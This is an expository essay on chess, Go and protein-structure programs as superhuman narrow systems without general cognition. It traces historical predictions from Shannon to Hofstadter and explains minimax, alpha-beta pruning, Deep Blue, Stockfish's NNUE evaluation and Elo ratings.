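# Chess, Go and protein structure prediction as superhuman narrow systems without general cognition

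## The claim and the terms it uses

Over the past three decades, computer programs have overtaken people at several tasks that used to serve as tests of intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary laptop, now plays chess better than any human. In March 2016, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one. According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), specialists had expected such a win to be at least another ten years away. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

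None of these programs can do anything else. Stockfish cannot read a sentence or play draughts, which uses the same board as chess and has simpler rules. A chess master can read, and can pick up draughts in an afternoon. The programs that became able to beat everyone at chess were not generally intelligent, although the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that any such program would be. It was natural to suppose that a person's skill at chess came from the same general ability as their other skills. The implications for chess, and for tasks that matter more, depend a good deal on what "superhuman", "narrow" and "general" mean.

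### Superhuman, narrow, general

A system is **superhuman** if it is better than every human at a stated task under stated conditions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It played a restricted version with 16 characters, while the full game has over 100. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found strategies that beat it reliably. It was therefore not superhuman at Dota 2, or even at the restricted version. Where no human competes at the task, as with predicting protein shapes, a claim of superhuman performance has to state what the system is being compared with, such as an earlier program or a laboratory measurement.

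A **narrow system** is a trained or programmed system that performs one task or a small fixed family of tasks and cannot take up others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes narrow systems similarly: they are competent only at a specific set of tasks, cannot carry what they have learned into very different contexts, and cannot interpret their task in the light of the wider world. The definition here includes small families of tasks to cover programs like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero is still narrow, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classifies it, because its designers train it afresh for each game, and a network trained on chess cannot play shogi.

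**General cognition** is internal processing that models the world beyond one task and can be applied to new tasks without retraining. This is too much to test at once, so it helps to split it into three criteria.

- *Transfer.* Given a new task, can the system do it without retraining? This one is easy to check from outside: hand over the rules of draughts and see what happens.
- *A model of the world beyond the task.* Does the system represent anything outside the task, for instance that its opponent is a person who gets tired? Behaviour gives hints here, but settling the matter may require looking at the system's internal workings.
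- *Goals across domains.* Does the system pursue aims in many different settings? A well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Chollet quotes, makes this the core of intelligence: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

A system can transfer what it learns to new tasks without modeling the wider world. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. AdA handles many variants it never met in training, with few or no examples, so it has a real but limited form of transfer. But all of those tasks are in the same simulated world, and nothing in the result suggests that AdA models anything outside it.

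Another reason to fix the criteria beforehand is the "AI effect", which Chollet discusses. The historian Pamela McCorduck used this name for critics' habit of replying, each time a computer did something clever, that it wasn't really thinking. If "general cognition" just means whatever machines can't yet do, every machine lacks it by definition, and finding that these systems lack it is worthless.

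### A scale with two axes

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), is the best-known attempt to rate a system's *performance* (how it compares with people at a given task) separately from its *generality* (the range of tasks over which it reaches that standard). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Above the first level of performance, the paper compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so it compares a writing program with literate adults.

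| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | calculator software | human workers coordinated by computer |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
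| 4, Exceptional (earlier "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

Deep Blue and AlphaGo sit one level below the top although they beat the best players alive, plausibly because winning one match against one champion falls short of outperforming everybody. AlphaGo also lost a game to Lee. AlphaFold is at Level 5 because the authors judge that it does its single task better than the world's top scientists. They warn that all these placements are approximate until someone builds a standard set of tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival definitions of AGI, similarly argues that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs more specification.

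A different objection concerns the other axis, generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in steps, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no property. Chollet had already argued that generality is a spectrum. His lowest level is programs that cannot generalise at all because they never meet anything new, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possibility. Next comes *local* generalisation, which handles new cases of a known kind, then *broad* generalisation across a whole field of activity such as driving, and finally *extreme* generalisation to entirely new tasks. His only example of the last in 2019 was humans, and possibly other intelligent species. I think a yes-or-no split is crude for a chatbot.

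A coarse scale of generality does little harm when classifying a chess engine, which sits at the narrow end however finely the scale is divided. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) reaches the same result by scoring systems on ten cognitive components worth 10% each, so mastering only one earns at most 10%.

By design, the Morris scheme rates systems on what they can do, not how they do it, and this limit matters more here. A system's place in the narrow column is therefore relevant to transfer, the first of the three criteria, but does not settle what the system represents internally.

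### How the programs work, in outline

In chess, White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible sequences after one move each. A **game tree** represents all the possible continuations as branches. **Search** means examining some of these continuations before choosing a move. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so a program stops partway and applies an **evaluation function**, a rule or network that scores a position without playing it out. A simple evaluation function for chess adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9.

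The classical way to combine the two is *minimax*, which assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5, and move B allows replies that lead to +1 and 0. Move A could lead to the highest score, but a competent opponent will choose the reply that leads to −5, so the program plays B, where the worst score is 0.

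A **neural network** is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. Training gradually changes the weights to improve the outputs. A game program may use one network as the evaluation function and another, called a **policy network**, to give each available move a probability, so that the program can concentrate its search on promising moves.

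**Reinforcement learning** trains a system by reward. The system acts, receives a score such as a win or a loss, and becomes more likely to make the choices that led to good scores. In **self-play**, the system plays against a copy or earlier version of itself, which provides a steady supply of games against an opponent of about the right strength. A **language model** is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason in words. Its training text covers a vast range of subjects, so the same model can discuss chess, draughts and protein chemistry, regardless of how well it plays chess.

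### Measuring strength

Claims about chess strength usually come as **Elo ratings**, numbers whose differences predict the expected score between two players in the same rating pool. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a player rated 2,400 against one rated 2,000, the exponent is −400/400 = −1. Since 10⁻¹ = 0.1, E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points a game. Over 100 games that is about 91 points. The formula gives only the total, which could come from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. After each game, the player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

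The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction the same, so a rating of 3,400 has meaning only within its pool. An engine's rating from computer games therefore can't be compared directly with a human's rating from tournament games. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the statistician Berg worked with engines rated from 2,901 to 3,496, at a time when the highest-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2,872. If those ratings shared a scale, the top engine's 624-point lead would predict a score of about 0.97 per game against Carlsen, but they come from separate sets of games, which don't show how the two scales line up.

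Berg also found that players rated far below their opponents score somewhat better than the formula predicts among humans, but worse than it predicts among engines. So even adding a constant to every rating on one list would not make the scales match. The engines are certainly stronger than Carlsen, but only games between humans and engines could show by how many points.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument from narrow success runs as follows.

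1. A system is superhuman at task T.
2. The system has no general cognition.
3. So T does not require general cognition.
4. Other valuable tasks resemble T in the ways that matter, so they may not require it either.

The third claim follows from the first two, provided T stays the same throughout. If one system does a task without some ability, the task can be done without that ability. But success at restricted Dota 2 supports a conclusion only about restricted Dota 2. Chollet accepts the conclusion for chess. He grants that human players use planning, learning and several kinds of memory, but holds that chess requires none of them, because a program can reach the same results by shortcuts unrelated to human thought.

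The second claim is that the system lacks a model of the world beyond its task. This is compatible with a rich model of the task itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) credits AlphaFold with "an intuitive understanding of proteins" far beyond that of any human. If that is right, AlphaFold contains a rich model of proteins, and it would be misleading to describe it as mere calculation. But proteins are AlphaFold's task, so this model would not be evidence against the claim.

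A harder objection is that the people who built the system used general cognition to do it. Chollet attributes the intelligence of a chess program to its engineers, who could have applied their minds to many other problems. This objection doesn't refute the third claim if that claim is about what the program needs while it plays. But it does weaken any suggestion that general cognition is no longer needed, because each new narrow system may need another team of generally intelligent people to design it.

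Most of the dispute is about the fourth claim, which is an analogy and has to be argued task by task. Chollet gives a reason to think it applies quite widely. He argues that a program with almost no power to generalise could master any task for which unlimited training data can be generated, including video games. The program would store a huge table of situations with a good action for each, and handle any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. The analogy is harder to extend to tasks without such data, and more broadly to those that are not *closed*, meaning that their states, permitted actions and measure of success are not all fixed in advance. Hughes and colleagues make this point about AlphaGo. They argue that the rules of Go keep the search for new strategies manageable, and that self-play of that kind cannot by itself produce science or technology that depends on combining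 insights from unrelated fields.

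## Why chess was expected to require general intelligence

Before any program played chess well, the only strong players were people. Several early AI researchers inferred what a machine would need from how people play, and some concluded that a champion program would need much of human intelligence. Others made weaker claims that are easily confused with this one.

### The predictions of 1950 to 1979

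The first article on programming a computer to play chess was *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950). He presented the problem as theoretical and perhaps of no practical importance. He liked chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Ensmenger (2011), in the computer chess history *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, counts Shannon among those who took mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence. Shannon was more guarded in his article. He noted that people generally consider chess to require "thinking", and said that a chess program would force them either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by the word. He did not say there which he would choose, or suggest that the program could do anything else.

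Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who created one of the first chess programs, wrote in 1958 that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger misattributes the line to a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase.) According to Ensmenger, they also wanted the program to make good moves for the right reasons, and valued computer chess only as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. A winning program would reveal a good deal about human thinking if it won by imitating it, but might otherwise reveal very little.

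Simon gave the best-known forecast in a speech at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh in November 1957. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected that in that time a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast covers only when a computer would become champion, not what else it could do. But together with the remark about the core of human intellect, it suggests that they hoped to get close to that core by the late 1960s. The chess forecast was about thirty years early. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI forecasts.

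The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human expertise depends on an informal sense of context that formal rules cannot capture. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), he attacked forecasts like Simon's and pointed out that no program could yet play a decent game of chess. A ten-year-old had beaten one of the leading ones. AI researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program from MIT, which beat him soundly. Dreyfus is often remembered as having said that computers would never play chess, but he complained in print that he had never said so. Ensmenger points out that Dreyfus had never claimed to be a skilled player and that the result was irrelevant to his larger critique. His claim was about how people think, so a program that wins at chess by some other method does not refute it.

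Douglas Hofstadter made the strongest prediction, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, so one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He labelled his speculations about AI as personal opinions that might change.

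Hofstadter thought that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", meaning to stop following a procedure and look at it from outside. By his argument, a program with this ability could also look at chess from outside and get bored with it, and its makers could no longer confine it to the game.

Not everyone found this plausible. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reread the book after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, in 1996. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him. (He quotes Hofstadter as writing "chess programs" where the book has "chess players", which doesn't affect the sense.)

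### From human method to task requirement

The reasoning behind the stronger predictions goes roughly like this.

1. People who play chess well use memory, planning, analogy and judgement.
2. People use the same abilities for many other things, so these abilities are general.
3. Any system that plays chess well must use the same abilities.
4. So any system that plays chess well has general abilities.

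The third premise, usually unstated, is in effect that there is only one way to play chess well. The argument fails without it, because the first two premises are about people and could both be true even if a machine played in a completely different way.

Chess's reputation made it easy to miss the gap between chess skill and general intelligence. Ensmenger describes how people had long treated chess as one of the highest achievements of the intellect, and how early computer firms looked for chess players when hiring programmers. Chess players may have made good programmers, but that would show only that the two skills go together in people, who use the same brain for both.

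Still, the third premise was reasonable at the time, because every strong player that anyone had been able to examine was human. That includes the players who hid inside the Mechanical Turk, a famous supposed chess machine that toured for 84 years from 1770 and beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon.

Another reason to expect chess to require general intelligence was the number of possible continuations. Ensmenger gives an average of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, counting both players' turns, which makes 38⁸⁴ continuations, a number with 133 digits. No player can examine them all, so players have to choose which to consider, and people choose by judgement. Studies found that human players seldom look more than one or two moves ahead, and rely instead on recognising patterns and on rules of thumb. If people play so well while examining so few continuations, it is natural to think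 that their strength comes from judgement.

Shannon himself found this persuasive. He distinguished Type A programs, which examine every continuation to a limited depth, from Type B programs, which examine only the promising ones, as a strong human player would. He expected Type A programs to be slow and weak, and preferred Type B.

Neither Shannon nor anyone else could know how strong a Type A program would become on much faster computers. Such a program can make up for a fairly crude evaluation function by searching an enormous number of continuations, without choosing moves as a person does. According to Ensmenger, this approach dominated computer chess competitions by the end of the 1960s, partly because the same program played better on a faster computer.

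A machine that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 was a small piece of earlier evidence against the third premise. It could play the endgame of king and rook against king without human help, so at least one tiny part of chess did not require thought. Someone who believed that the full game required intelligence could still fairly have replied that the rest was different.

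Hofstadter's version also rests on a claim about intelligence itself, that real intelligence requires the ability to step outside a system. He may have been right about that, but to apply it he still had to assume the third premise, that beating everyone at chess takes real intelligence.

### What Davis and Hofstadter concluded

When Davis wrote his review, Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue in their 1996 match, but Deep Blue could beat almost anyone else. Davis already considered the prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could only produce a next move of extraordinary quality. It could not talk about poetry or learn, and in his view it knew "astonishingly little about chess". It could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one (it can't, because bishops move diagonally).

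Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. He argued that Kasparov won because he could step outside the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. Davis gave no analysis of the games to support this, and Kasparov lost the rematch the following year. Davis had already written that even if a later program overcame this human advantage within a chess match, a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the value of abstraction in general and no longer implies that a chess champion needs it.

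Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in February 1996, after Deep Blue won the first game of a match it went on to lose to Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. (Ensmenger presents this as a response to the 1997 match, but the article he cites is from 1996.) In 2007 Hofstadter said he would not have predicted that such a boring kind of program could beat the world champion, and he still saw nothing like human thought in it.

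The comparison with flight directly contradicts the third premise. Birds fly by flapping, and for a long time they were the best fliers anyone could study, but flapping turned out to be only one way to fly.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

Some researchers instead valued chess as a good subject for experiments. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess by calling chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed this fruit fly in the laboratory because it is simple and convenient, and because what they learn from it applies to other organisms. Kronrod's comparison implies that building a chess champion would teach researchers things they could use elsewhere. This is a weaker claim than Hofstadter's, because it doesn't require the champion to be generally intelligent. But researchers would learn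 less of general use if the program won by a method that works only for chess.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published weeks after Kasparov's defeat, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

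He named three human methods that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess.

- *Selecting moves.* People consider only a few promising moves in each position. Early programs did this too, but sometimes threw out good moves. From about 1969, programs played better by examining everything, which was feasible because a chess position has only about 40 moves. (McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.)
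- *Analogy.* An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position. Later programs dropped this, and spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times over.
- *Partitioning.* People often analyse the two sides of the board somewhat separately and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs of the time would be unable to search deeply.

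The first two show that researchers had human-like methods and gave them up because the alternative won more games. McCarthy blamed this on the fixation with tournaments. Funding did not help either. In the 1970s, McCarthy told a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's chess program contributed to recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support.

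McCarthy made an inference about the third method, partitioning, much like the one that had failed for chess. He wrote that it was "absolutely necessary for Go", where a position can have up to 361 moves, and that Go programs were weak because nobody knew how to make them partition a board well. That people play Go this way doesn't establish that a program must. McCarthy may still have been right, since a neural network might learn to partition a board without anyone programming it to.

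Ensmenger largely agrees with McCarthy's verdict and explains how the field reached that point. Clear rules and clear winners don't fully explain why researchers chose chess, since draughts, Nim and Go have them too. Chess also had prestige in the West, a written notation, a large library of recorded games, a rating system and a tournament circuit. These made progress easy to measure and to show to the public at a time when much of AI had few results. But ratings and tournaments measured only whether a program won. Researchers dropped their early aim of simulating human thought, and Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory.

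The criticism that chess absorbed effort that might have produced more general methods is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what the researchers would otherwise have found. Ensmenger also wrote in 2011 that computer chess had never found a second research use, as the fruit fly did when biologists began using it to study whole populations. That part of his verdict is now out of date, because AlphaZero has since learned chess by a method that also works for Go and shogi.

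### The charge of redefining intelligence

Some AI researchers see concessions like Hofstadter's as an evasion. In their view, people stopped saying that chess required thought once a machine could play it. McCorduck named this pattern the "AI effect". *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) gives a similar account, though Newell warns that he was a partisan in some of the history he describes. He wrote that in each period people deny machines whichever mental abilities seem problematic at the time. The argument was about purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s. By the 1960s, when programs had begun to solve problems, some people said that machines could never really learn.

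The reply is that Deep Blue's success taught people something about chess. Someone who says "chess doesn't require thought after all" may have changed their mind about either thought or chess, and what they said beforehand helps show which. In 1979 Hofstadter described general intelligence as including the ability to step outside a system, and suggested that a program with it might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could do neither, so it was not generally intelligent by the standard he had set before the event. He kept that standard and gave up his belief that chess required general intelligence, so he took neither of the options Shannon had offered, which were to admit that machines think or to narrow the concept of thinking.

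Newell's example from the 1960s also contains two claims. A critic could be right that a particular problem-solving program didn't learn, as Davis was about Deep Blue, but was wrong to say that machines never would. Pointing out that a program lacks an ability doesn't redefine anything, but it also isn't enough to show that all future programs will lack it.

The charge is stronger against something else Hofstadter said in 1996. His book had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to composing music or writing literature. He now ranked it below them because, he said, they require a soul and deal with emotions and mortality in a way that chess does not. They may require this, but the argument again infers from how people do something that a machine would have to do it the same way, and his own comparison with flight is a reason to distrust that inference.

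Deep Blue showed only that a machine with enough computing power can play championship chess without human-like judgement. McCarthy estimated that play at that level took many millions of times as much computing as a human player uses. A program that can examine only as many positions as a person does may still need something like judgement to choose them. McCarthy thought champion-level play was possible with far less computing, and proposed tournaments that severely limited it, perhaps to one second per move on identical personal computers, so that programs would have to win by better methods.

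## How chess engines passed human players

Deep Blue in 1997 and Stockfish today both choose their moves by the same basic rule, minimax, which Shannon described in 1950. In the half-century after his article, computers got much faster, and programmers found ways to get the same answer by examining far fewer positions and better ways to score the positions they did examine.

### Minimax and the branches it can skip

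Minimax assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. To look several turns ahead, the program scores the positions at a chosen depth and works backwards. Each earlier position gets the highest score among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

Here is a tree with three possible moves and three replies to each.

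| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +2, +6 | +2 |
| B | −1, +8, +5 | −1 |
| C | +5, +3, +7 | +3 |

Plain minimax evaluates all nine end positions and plays C. **Alpha-beta pruning** reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program goes through the table from left to right and top to bottom. The first row shows that A is worth +2. The first reply to B scores −1, so the opponent can hold B to −1 or less. The other two replies cannot raise B's value, because the opponent would choose one of them only if it scored even lower. B is therefore worse than A, and the program skips those two replies. It still has to check all three replies to C, so it evaluates seven positions instead of nine.

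The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves and replies. If it starts with C, it is guaranteed +3 and can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth +2. If it also examines the strongest reply to each move first, it evaluates three positions for C and one each for A and B, five in total. In deeper trees, the program applies the same reasoning for both players. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, and beta is the highest score the opponent can already hold it to.

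With 35 legal moves in each position, a search of eight turns (four by each player) has 35⁸ end positions, or about 2.3 trillion. To be sure of the best move's value, the program has to establish that the player making it can get at least that value and that the opponent can prevent anything better.

- It can get at least this much. This takes one good move at each of its own turns and every possible reply at each of the opponent's four turns, so 35⁴ end positions.
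- The opponent can hold it to no more than this. This takes every move at the program's four turns and one good reply to each, so another 35⁴.

The two sets share one sequence, so the best case is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. (For the small tree above, the same reasoning gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.) At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, searching 2.3 trillion positions would take over three hours, while searching 3 million would take about 0.015 seconds.

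A program gets the full saving only if it tries the best move first in every position. It can't know which move is best before searching, so it guesses, for example by starting with captures and with moves that came out well in a shallower search. McCarthy, who criticized treating computer chess as a sport, was one of the inventors of the method. In 1956 he recommended it to Alex Bernstein of IBM, who was writing a chess program, but Bernstein was not convinced.

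### Deep Blue

Deep Blue linked 30 computers, each with 16 special-purpose chess chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) attributes most of the machine's computing power to these 480 chips. Each chip generated legal moves, evaluated positions and controlled part of the search. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996.

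One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credit its speed, but also its complex evaluation function, its use of a database of grandmaster games and its strong emphasis on *search extensions*, which follow some lines of play further than others.

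Chess engines extend the search along some lines because a search that stops at a fixed depth can end in the middle of an exchange. If the last move in a line is a queen capturing a defended pawn, the evaluation function counts the pawn as won, even though the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Deep Blue typically searched six to eight moves ahead, but searched some lines to twenty or more.

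People supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge:

- *The evaluation function* had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. The engineers chose what to count, such as the safety of the king or control of space in the centre. They set the relative weights by analysing thousands of master games, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped with the fine-tuning before the 1997 match.
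- *The opening book*, a store of prepared moves for the start of the game, had over 4,000 positions. Three other grandmasters provided it, and a second database summarised 700,000 grandmaster games.
- *The endgame tables* gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces and many with six. Computers build such tables by working backwards from checkmate, so at that stage the program can look up the answer.

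The machine generated the moves, scored the resulting positions and compared the scores. None of the people who contributed to it was as strong a player as Kasparov, so its advantage over them came from the search.

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match against Deep Blue, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth, losing the match 3.5–2.5. The rules allowed IBM's team to modify the program between games, and the team fixed weaknesses that the match had exposed, so Kasparov was playing against both the machine and the people watching him play.

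In the first game, a bug made Deep Blue pick a legal move at random. Kasparov reportedly took the pointless move as a sign of superior intelligence. Evidently even the world's best player could not tell from a move what kind of process had produced it.

### After Deep Blue

Deep Blue's narrow win left some doubt about who was stronger, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. A year later Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, without losing a game.

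| Year | Program and hardware | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, special-purpose supercomputer | 200 million | beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior, commercially available computer | 3 million | drew 3–3 with Kasparov |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, computer with two Intel processors | 8 million | beat Kramnik 4–2 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, mobile phone | under 20,000 | won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 out of 10 |

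The phone examined less than a ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue. Its tournament performance corresponded to a rating of 2,898, higher than any human player's. However, it played ten games against much weaker opponents than Kasparov, which is weak evidence of how it would have done against him. McCarthy had argued in 1997 that champion-level play was possible with far less computing than Deep Blue used, and the phone's result suggests that he was right.

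### How Stockfish works

Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. It also skips moves that probably won't affect the result, which makes it far more selective than basic alpha-beta but sometimes causes errors.

One such method is the *null move*. Having a turn is an advantage in most positions, so the program tests what would happen if the player to move passed, which the rules forbid. If the position would still be so good for that player that the opponent would have avoided it, a real move would almost certainly be good enough too, and the program drops the branch after a shallow search. The method can fail in endgames where every move worsens the player's position, so programs restrict its use there. Stockfish also searches moves that come late in its ordering less deeply, then searches them more deeply if the shallow result is surprisingly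 good.

The other major change is in the evaluation function. Stockfish now uses a small neural network to score positions for its search. Yu Nasu invented this type of network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", in 2018 for shogi.

In the basic design, each input to the network represents a particular piece on a particular square, and each unit in the first layer adds up the weights for the inputs that are switched on. If a knight moves to an empty square, one input goes off, another comes on, and the rest stay the same. The program can then update each unit's total by subtracting one weight and adding another, rather than adding up some thirty weights again. The later layers are small and quick to compute. Speed matters because the search calls the evaluation function millions of times a second, so a slower network would have to be much more accurate to be worth using.

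Stockfish 12 introduced the network in 2020 and typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor. (A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the players swapping colours.) Stockfish also kept its hand-written evaluation until version 16.1 removed it in 2024.

The developers of Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions. They had scored these with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, the self-taught program that had beaten an earlier Stockfish. So people no longer set the value of a safe king by hand. They still choose the network's inputs, which in this version include new ones for pairs of pawns. They also write the search and test changes to it, using computer time that volunteers donate.

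### How strong engines are now

The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project that plays engines against each other, rate Stockfish at about 3,650 in their main list, where each side has 15 minutes for 40 moves. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, explains that the testers adjust the time to match an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. The rating therefore does not depend on specialized hardware. Banks also advises readers to consult other lists.

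Those lists show how much a rating depends on its pool. *CEGT*, another engine rating list, puts Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on a single processor (Schüle, 2026). The same version is rated 4,093 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. An engine called Reckless leads it there by 8 points, within the margin of error. The gap between Stockfish and its closest rivals can therefore be very small, although Stockfish has won every main event of the two leading engine championships since 2020.

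Stockfish's lead over human players is hard to measure because almost nobody now plays top engines on equal terms. Its developers say it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. They have an interest in saying so, but the record of the 2000s supports the claim, and engines have improved greatly since then. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 14 was already at least 400 Elo points stronger than a leading engine from 2016, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91 points per game.

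People can still beat an engine that starts with less material. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, a strong engine, 5–1 when it started each game without one of its knights. So "superhuman at chess" here means superhuman from the normal starting position.

### What the rules of chess do for the search

Looking ahead in chess relies on rules that define exactly which moves are legal and what position each one leads to. When a program considers a knight move twelve turns ahead, it can compute the resulting position without error and treat it as if it had occurred.

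This rule lets a program calculate some of what people judge. For example, a knight can *fork* the king and queen by attacking both at once. Players learn to recognise forks and to look for squares where one might be possible. A program that can only count material has no concept of a fork, but if it searches a few turns ahead, it finds that the knight can take the queen after every legal reply. It plays the fork because the resulting positions score better. A simple evaluation function and an exact rule therefore give a program much of what human players have to learn as patterns.

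Small errors in predicting the next position would quickly make this search unreliable. If a program predicted each position correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get a line of sixteen turns entirely right only 44% of the time. Because the search looks for the highest score, it would also tend to favour lines whose scores were inflated by errors. Someone deciding how to raise a complaint with an employer cannot list the possible replies, let alone calculate the situation after each, so no amount of computing power would make this kind of search work for that decision.

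The exact rule doesn't remove the need for judgement entirely. The search has to stop somewhere, and from then on everything depends on the evaluation function. (Some neural networks now play strong chess with no search at all, so in them the network has to do the whole job.)

### Is it just brute force?

People often say that chess engines win by brute force and so have no intelligence, which was a fair description of the strongest programs around 1980. Cray Blitz, which won the world computer championship in 1983, originally discarded some moves in every position, but its programmers switched to examining every move when they got a faster computer.

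Exhaustive search is a poor description of later engines. Deep Fritz searched 17 to 18 turns deep on average in the middlegame against Kramnik. At 35 moves per position, even perfectly ordered alpha-beta would need to examine about 81 trillion end positions to search 17 turns. At 8 million a second, that would take almost four months, but Deep Fritz had only minutes. Programs also save work by storing positions that they can reach by more than one route, but this alone could hardly account for the gap. Most of the remaining saving must have come from skipping moves that might have mattered but usually didn't. These engines make Shannon's preference for programs that examine only promising continuations look much better than it did in 1983.

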